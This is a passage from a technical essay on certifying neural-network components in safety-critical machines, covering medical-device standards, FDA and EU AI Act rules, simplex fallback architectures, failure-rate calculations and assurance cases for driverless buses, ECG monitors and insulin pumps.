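Full-size public services have progressed more slowly. The LTA had planned to run six 16-seat autonomous buses on two public routes from mid-2026, with bus drivers on board as safety operators. By October only one had passed its closed-circuit test. The Straits Times' *Plan to test driverless buses on 2 SBST routes called off* reports that the authority dropped the plan and is now considering simpler uses first, such as shuttles for a company's employees. Narrowing the operational design domain in this way is a reasonable response to weak evidence, because a regulator can do it without understanding the networks.

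### Risk management and software rules for medical devices

Medical device makers begin with ISO 14971, the standard for risk management. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and leads from hazards through a chain of events to an injured patient. For a VAE that filters ECG recordings before a diagnostic network, the chain might look like this, with invented numbers. One patient in 100 has a heart disease that the diagnostic network never learned. The filter lets 40% of these patients' recordings through, the network reports a healthy heart for half of those, and the delay seriously harms one in 20 of the patients concerned. The risk is

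0.01 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0001

or one patient in 10,000. The manufacturer compares this with a limit that it has set itself, because ISO 14971 doesn't say how much risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try to make the design safer, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. Any risk that remains has to be weighed against the medical benefit.

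The 40% is the least reliable number in the calculation, because the manufacturer can measure it only on the diseases chosen for the test. Ibrahim and colleagues' VAE did far better on thickened heart muscle than on heart attacks, so a manufacturer that tested only on the easier disease could considerably underestimate the risk.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical software, does not use such estimates to set the level of rigour. Engineers must assume that the software will fail and assess how much harm could result. Software belongs in class C if its failure could lead to death or serious injury, in class B if only lesser injury is possible, and in class A if no unacceptable risk would result. The classification takes account of safeguards outside the software. If a cardiologist reads every recording, the ECG filter may drop to a lower class because its misses no longer determine the patient's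 care.

For class C software, IEC 62304 requires developers to document a detailed design for every unit and verify that the code follows it. As in aviation, the code that runs a network can meet this requirement easily, while the weights remain unexplained. The standard doesn't require structural coverage. It has a useful category for a VAE obtained from elsewhere, "software of unknown provenance". The manufacturer must state what it needs from such software and consider how the software's failures could harm a patient.

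In the United States, a medical device's route to market depends on its risk. Most devices get clearance by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, and the highest-risk devices need full premarket approval, usually with clinical trials. The FDA reviews the network as part of the device and judges it by how its outputs compare with a reference, such as the diagnoses of several cardiologists.

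### Retraining a monitor under a change plan

A fixed approval doesn't suit software that developers want to keep improving. The National Academies argue that developers of machines that operate in the open world need to continually collect new cases, retrain the network and adjust the rest of the system. Yet a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In 2022 Congress created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

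The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company sells a wearable heart monitor with a VAE filter. After a year, it finds that the filter rejects too many recordings made during exercise, so it wants to retrain the VAE on more of these recordings. The protocol for this change could have four steps.

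1. The company collects new recordings, has cardiologists label them, and keeps a test set that nobody uses for training.
2. It retrains the VAE with the same design and settings from several random seeds, and picks one version by a rule fixed in advance.
3. It measures false alarms on familiar recordings and misses on a list of diseases absent from training, with separate results for groups such as older patients.
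4. If every result is within its limit, the company releases the update, tells users what has changed and watches for signs that it should go back to the old version.

The statistics in step 3 deserve attention. Say the test set has 500 recordings of unlearned diseases. The old VAE flags 300 of them and the new one 290, a drop of two percentage points. The two versions disagree on 60 recordings, of which the old one alone flags 35 and the new one alone 25. The standard error of the drop is then

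√(60 − 10²/500) / 500 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

and with 95% confidence the new version is at most about 4.5 points worse. It passes if the plan allows a loss of five points and fails if the plan allows three. The company had to choose this limit before it saw the result, which is the main strength of such a plan.

The choice of data is riskier than the arithmetic. Some of the new exercise recordings could come from people with undiagnosed heart disease. If the company trained the VAE on them as familiar, the filter would learn to accept recordings that show the disease. Even healthy exercise recordings cause trouble if the diagnostic network was never trained on any. The old filter was right to reject them, and retraining only the VAE would pass them to a network that still hasn't learned from such recordings. The plan should therefore allow new kinds of recording into the VAE's training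 set only after tests have shown that the diagnostic network handles them correctly.

The impact assessment must also cover the rest of the device. A filter that rejects fewer recordings makes the diagnostic network run more often, which drains the battery faster, and the monitor cannot protect the patient once the battery is empty.

A plan can't cover a new intended use, so the company would need a new submission if it wanted to advertise the filter as a detector of heart attacks. A plan also doesn't solve the problem of unlisted diseases, because every retrained version is checked against the same list that the company wrote at the start. Underspecification makes this worse, because each new version may behave differently on a disease that isn't on the list.

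A bus maker has no equally direct equivalent. Under UN Regulation 156, which governs software updates, it must assess whether a retrained monitor affects the approved vehicle type and, if so, return to the approval authority.

### The EU's AI Act

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation governs medical devices. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence, including a clinical evaluation. A closed-loop insulin pump belongs in the highest risk class because its own measurements determine the treatment.

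The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, including rules on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so a VAE that serves as a safety component in a device assessed by a notified body will have to comply from August 2028. In December 2025, the Commission proposed applying the Act to medical devices only indirectly, which would make that date much less important for them.

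Neither date applies directly to a driverless bus. The AI Act leaves vehicles under type-approval law but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The recitals of the valet-parking regulation of March 2026 don't mention the AI Act, so it is still unclear how this will work.

Among the rules for medical devices, the Act comes closest to requiring an explanation, because users must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. A VAE filter could probably meet this requirement by providing a score, its tested error rates and a warning about diseases it tends to miss. Doctors would then know how far to trust an alarm, though not why a particular recording had caused it.

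The Act also allows planned changes, at least for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider defined it in advance and the first assessment covered it. This resembles the American change plan, but in the EU the notified body also has to accept the change under the device rules.

### Evidence in place of an explanation

Road authorities and medical regulators both judge the network from outside. A road authority relies on the vehicle's behaviour in chosen scenarios, an audit of the company that built it, and a promise to report what happens afterwards. A medical regulator relies on measured agreement with clinical diagnoses or outcomes, and a record of how the manufacturer found and reduced each risk.

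The medical evidence is stronger in one respect, because a manufacturer can test an ECG filter on thousands of stored recordings from real patients, including patients with diseases left out of training, and count the misses without endangering anyone. A bus maker has to stage dangerous scenes with dummies or simulate them, and a VAE may respond differently to these than to real scenes.

The road evidence shows more clearly how components interact. The Singapore shuttle had a near miss with pedestrians it had detected, and only a test of the complete vehicle could expose that kind of fault. A study that compares an ECG filter's alarms with stored diagnoses doesn't show whether doctors would act on those alarms or start ignoring them after too many false ones.

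Medical regulators can also accept weaker evidence about a network when a doctor makes the final decision. An artificial pancreas lacks that safeguard because it delivers insulin while the patient is asleep and no clinician checks the dose. Clinical trials can show that patients do well on average, but a few hundred participants may never experience the combination of sensor fault and falling glucose that a VAE would handle badly. For that case, the pump needs a safe action it can take on its own, just as a bus without a safety operator does.

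## Fallback controllers and the failure rates they can support

A certifier can more easily accept a network that nobody can explain if the machine has a safe action to fall back on. The simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s to try out new controllers safely, relies on such an action. In normal operation, a learned controller drives the bus. At every step, a monitor checks whether a simpler, verified fallback controller could still bring the bus to safety, and a switch hands control to the fallback before that becomes impossible. The fallback might only brake in a straight line. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* notes that it doesn't need to match the learned controller's abilities.

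The certifier then examines the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and treats the network's commands as suggestions. According to Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the network may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture should stop that behavior from affecting safety.

Aerospace engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a filter between the main controller and the machine. A simplex filter switches controllers, while another type gradually adjusts the command to keep it within safe limits. If a network's command is 50 km/h where only 30 is safe, the second type lets the bus continue at 30.

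ASTM F3269, the *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies this approach to aircraft. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to the usual evidence about how a component was developed, but only for the network. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in their paper *ASTM F3269* that if the network's function requires level A, the monitor, switch and fallback must all meet level A. In return, the manufacturer can upgrade the network after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

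### Conditions for the safety proof

A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the machine safe from there. The machine starts in a recoverable state. At each step, the switch passes on the network's command only if the monitor has verified that the next state will also be recoverable. Otherwise the fallback acts and keeps the machine in a recoverable state. The machine therefore stays safe whatever the network outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for driverless cars.

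The proof requires the switch to act in time, the fallback to be safe from the current state, and the monitor to detect every hazard. Nagarajan and colleagues turn the last two requirements into a check of the whole operating range. Each operating point needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the machine safe. If either is missing, the designers have to develop it or prohibit operation there. A bus company might have to keep its buses off an icy hill where braking can't guarantee a stop.

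Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested the design on a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and their speeds. The monitor computes

instability index = xᵀPx

where P is a matrix that the researchers calculated in advance so that states with an index below 1 should be recoverable. A small neural network normally balances the pendulum. If the index reaches 1, a simple linear controller takes over, and the network gets control back only once the index is below 0.1. This margin prevents rapid switching back and forth. In one test, a push left the network driving the pendulum towards instability, and the fallback steadied it.

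The pendulum's monitor did not fully meet the timing condition. It checked the current state rather than the next one, so a bad command could in principle have made the pendulum unrecoverable between two checks. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this, but they left out a prediction of the next state because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable states was cautious. The problem never occurred in their experiments. A certifier should still ask for the prediction. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that makes this prediction using a model of the machine. The model also needs evidence that it is accurate, since one that assumes a dry road will underestimate stopping distances on ice.

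The pendulum's computer had to deliver a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.98 milliseconds. The monitor therefore also checks that the network's output is fresh. In *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues describe two common responses to a late command: repeat the previous one or send zero. On a bus, sending zero could release the brakes during an emergency stop, while repeating the previous command could prolong an unwanted acceleration.

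### Monitors that measure distance

Nesti and colleagues' second machine was a wheeled rover that a neural network steered along a corridor. Its monitor and fallback used only a laser scanner, whose distance measurements conventional software can process. As the rover approached a wall or obstacle, the fallback limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stopped it. A person had to confirm the stop before the network could drive again.

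The rover stopped in time when the researchers drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands, the fallback limited the rover's speed, and the rover still reached the end of the corridor. The researchers recorded no missed obstacles or false stops, but they tested in their own laboratory's corridors and did not estimate a failure rate. They kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide.

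Bansal and colleagues use a similar monitor for a car, with a mathematical guarantee. Their laser-based detector is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the scanner and the software. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 metres, a person lying on the road with a height of 0.3 metres is certain to be detected only within 5 metres. A vehicle travelling at speed v, with a delay T before it brakes at deceleration a, needs a distance of

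vT + v²/(2a)

to stop. The simulated scanner took a measurement every half-second. With T = 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the vehicle can stop within 5 metres only if its speed is at most 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h. An engineer can check every number in this argument, which is impossible for a VAE's weights.

The guarantee assumes that the scanner works and that obstacles stand still. It also holds for obstacles moving away, but not for a pedestrian who steps in front of the car. Bansal and colleagues tested the design in CARLA with parked obstacles, clear daylight and no other traffic, so they didn't test that hazard either.

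### Late and false alarms from a VAE

An alarm for unfamiliar images can be much slower than a distance check. Ramakrishna and colleagues' β-VAE detector needed an average of 12.6 frames. At 13 frames per second, the delay is

12.6 / 13 ≈ 0.97 seconds

A bus at 40 km/h travels about 10.8 metres in that time, before braking begins. Braking at 5 metres per second squared takes another 12.3 metres, or about 23 metres in total. If the perception network overestimates the distance to an obstacle during the delay, the bus may accelerate towards it. The proof also needs a maximum delay, which an average doesn't provide.

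False alarms limit how sensitive the monitor can be. If it wrongly flags 1% of familiar frames, the number of alarms per hour is

0.01 × 13 × 3,600 = 468

or one every 7.7 seconds. A bus that stopped for each of them could not run a service. To have only one false stop in a ten-hour day, the monitor could wrongly flag just one frame in 468,000. The conformal alarm's running total reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

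A milder fallback may work better. Like the rover in its outer zones, the bus could slow to 20 km/h at the first sign of unfamiliar input and stop only if the evidence grows. Slowing down cuts its braking distance from 12 metres to about 3. A false alarm then delays the passengers, although sudden slowing can still endanger vehicles behind.

### Safe actions for a bus, an aircraft and an insulin pump

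Stopping is usually safe for a bus, but not on a railway crossing. If the fallback always brakes immediately, the bus must not enter the crossing unless it can clear it, and the monitor would need to check this before the bus reaches the tracks.

An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its fallback has to keep flying it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an example from an FAA specialist, in which a learning autopilot flies a small aircraft. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over, and the pilot can also disengage the autopilot or take the controls. The recovery function has to fly safely from every state where it might take over, so certifying it is a substantial task.

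Uncrewed aircraft allow a more drastic fallback. The German Aerospace Center designed a cargo aircraft that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it doesn't fly over populated land. This is acceptable because nobody is on board and the permitted area is unpopulated.

An insulin pump has no single action that is always safe. Continuing to deliver insulin is harmful when the patient's glucose is falling, but if the pump stops for many hours, a person with type 1 diabetes can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Even a low fixed dose can be wrong for a patient whose glucose is already too low.

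The right action also changes with time. A pump could pause insulin after a low reading, sound an alarm, and later return to the patient's usual background dose. But if the glucose sensor has failed, the fallback can't tell whether the patient has recovered. A proof would therefore need limits on how fast glucose can change during exercise, illness or an unreported meal, and these are much harder to establish than a limit on the bus's stopping distance.

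### Three billion hours of testing

A manufacturer could avoid these arguments by testing the complete machine for long enough. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below λ per hour takes about 3/λ hours of testing without a failure. Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so the test would take about 3 billion hours, or 82 years for a fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying ten hours a day. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and a change to the software could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

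A monitor seems to offer a shortcut. Suppose the network makes a hazardous error once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those errors. The rate of undetected errors is then

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per hour

Showing this rate directly would take 3 million hours of driving. Testing the two parts separately would take 3,000 hours of driving without a hazardous error and 3,000 hazardous errors that the monitor catches, but if the network makes one such error in 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 of them on the road also takes 3 million hours.

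Developers therefore have to stage the errors or test the monitor on unfamiliar images from other sources. The shortcut works only if the monitor misses the network's real errors as rarely as it misses the staged ones.

### Common causes of failure

The correct multiplication uses the monitor's miss rate on the inputs that make the network fail:

rate of undetected errors = rate of network errors × P(miss | network error)

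The vertical bar means "given". Replacing this probability with a miss rate from other tests assumes that the two components fail independently. Shared training data undermine this assumption. Suppose the people who labelled the images overlooked cyclists at dusk. The perception network learns to treat such cyclists as background, and the monitor, a VAE trained on the same images, learns to reconstruct them well. On the road, the network then ignores a cyclist and the monitor raises no alarm.

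Even a small overlap has a large effect. If 10% of the network's hazardous errors come from such shared faults and the monitor misses half of those, while it misses 0.1% of the rest, then

P(miss | network error) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0509

The rate of undetected errors is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, 51 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. The result could be much worse for the path planner that Advani and colleagues studied. Its failures were almost unrelated to how unfamiliar the camera images were, so a novelty alarm that went off on 5% of frames would catch only about 5% of them.

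Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it also affects conventional software. *GURU* (2026), which applies the simplex design to engineering software, cites experience from nuclear power plants. There, the main common-cause concern is a software fault shared by all identical copies, and the established defence is to use different designs.

A laser scanner gives the bus a more independent check than a second camera network would, because the scanner's conventional software has no training set that could contain the same labelling mistakes. But heavy spray could disturb both the camera and the laser, so they can still fail together.

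Bansal and colleagues examine when safety software can depend on a learned system's outputs. Their earlier design braked for every obstacle in view that the network had missed, including those in other lanes. The new one uses the learned system's lane estimates to brake fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane. They prove that this preserves the guarantee against obstacle-detection errors if the lane estimates are correct. They also prove that the safety software must not use any learned output on which the obstacle detector depends, because one error could then make both fail. A VAE monitor that reused the perception network's early layers would have this weakness.

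Their definition treats two functions as independent as long as neither feeds into the other. In their experiment, one end-to-end network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections, so a single unfamiliar image could cause errors in both, even though they count as independent.

Bansal and colleagues say the new design increases the risk only marginally if both outputs are wrong, but their own formulas allow a large increase. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error alone causes a failure, f₂ the probability that an undetected obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety software. If both outputs are wrong, the probability of failure is f₁ in the old design and

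f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

in the new one. With invented values of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5, it rises from 10% to 46%. Without any safety software, it would be 82%.

### Building the assurance case

*Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) builds assurance cases with Goal Structuring Notation, which draws the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. Engineers divide this claim into smaller goals, explain why they divided it that way, and attach evidence to the lowest goals. They also write down every assumption where the argument relies on it.

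For a bus with a laser monitor, the main claim might be that the bus will not hit a stationary obstacle on its approved route.

| Goal | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects the obstacle in time | Proof of the detection limit; tests with dummies | The scanner works and the obstacle is tall enough |
| The switch passes control to the fallback in time | Code review; timing measurements | The computer reserves enough time for the monitor |
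| The fallback stops the bus before the obstacle | Calculation of stopping distance; brake tests | The brakes work and the road has enough grip |

No goal in this part of the safety case depends on the perception network, so the engineers can retrain the network without changing this part. A separate goal would have to limit unnecessary stops. Retraining could change how often these occur, because a worse network might trigger the fallback more often.

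The assumptions need as much attention as the evidence. A scanner fault or an icy road can make the claim false even if every test result is correct. UL 4600 gives an assessor a basis for questioning these assumptions. The bus can check some of them in service, for instance by stopping if the scanner reports a fault.

Hartsell and colleagues consider test results generally insufficient for safety-critical systems, but observe that developers of learned components often rely on them almost entirely. Their software links each goal to the relevant component and its evidence, and stores the training data, trained networks and test results, so after retraining, engineers can trace which claims relied on the old network. Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, include the VAE monitor for emergency braking in the same set of tools. They want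 the machine to keep checking its safety argument while it operates.

### Whether a learned monitor moves the problem

If a VAE is the only component that can detect a hazard, adding a verified fallback moves the certification problem from the controller to the VAE. Even a fallback proven to brake correctly won't act if the VAE misses the hazard. For a function at level A or B, the VAE would have to meet that level too, and EASA doesn't yet accept learned components at those levels.

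The objection doesn't apply if the VAE only adds an alarm to a conventional monitor that already covers the hazard. The bus would switch to its fallback if either alarm went off, and the VAE could not cancel an alarm from the laser monitor. As with the extra alarm on the runway tracker, the certifier could then focus on false alarms, including whether the fallback would be safe whenever one occurred.

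The two monitors must also be isolated from each other, so that a fault in the VAE's software can't stop the laser monitor from working. Nesti and colleagues achieved a similar separation on a single chip by running the neural network in one virtual machine and the safety software in another, each with its own processor cores and memory. This approach also needs evidence that the separation holds, because both sides depend on the software that divides the chip.

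Some hazards have no conventional monitor. A laser scanner can measure the distance to a traffic light but can't tell whether the light is red. A radio link could send the light's state to the bus, and hand-written software could then check that the bus stops on red. But there is no equivalent transmission for a pedestrian who is about to step into the road. To avoid relying on a learned prediction of whether someone will step out, the bus would have to pass people at the kerb slowly enough to stop if one did.
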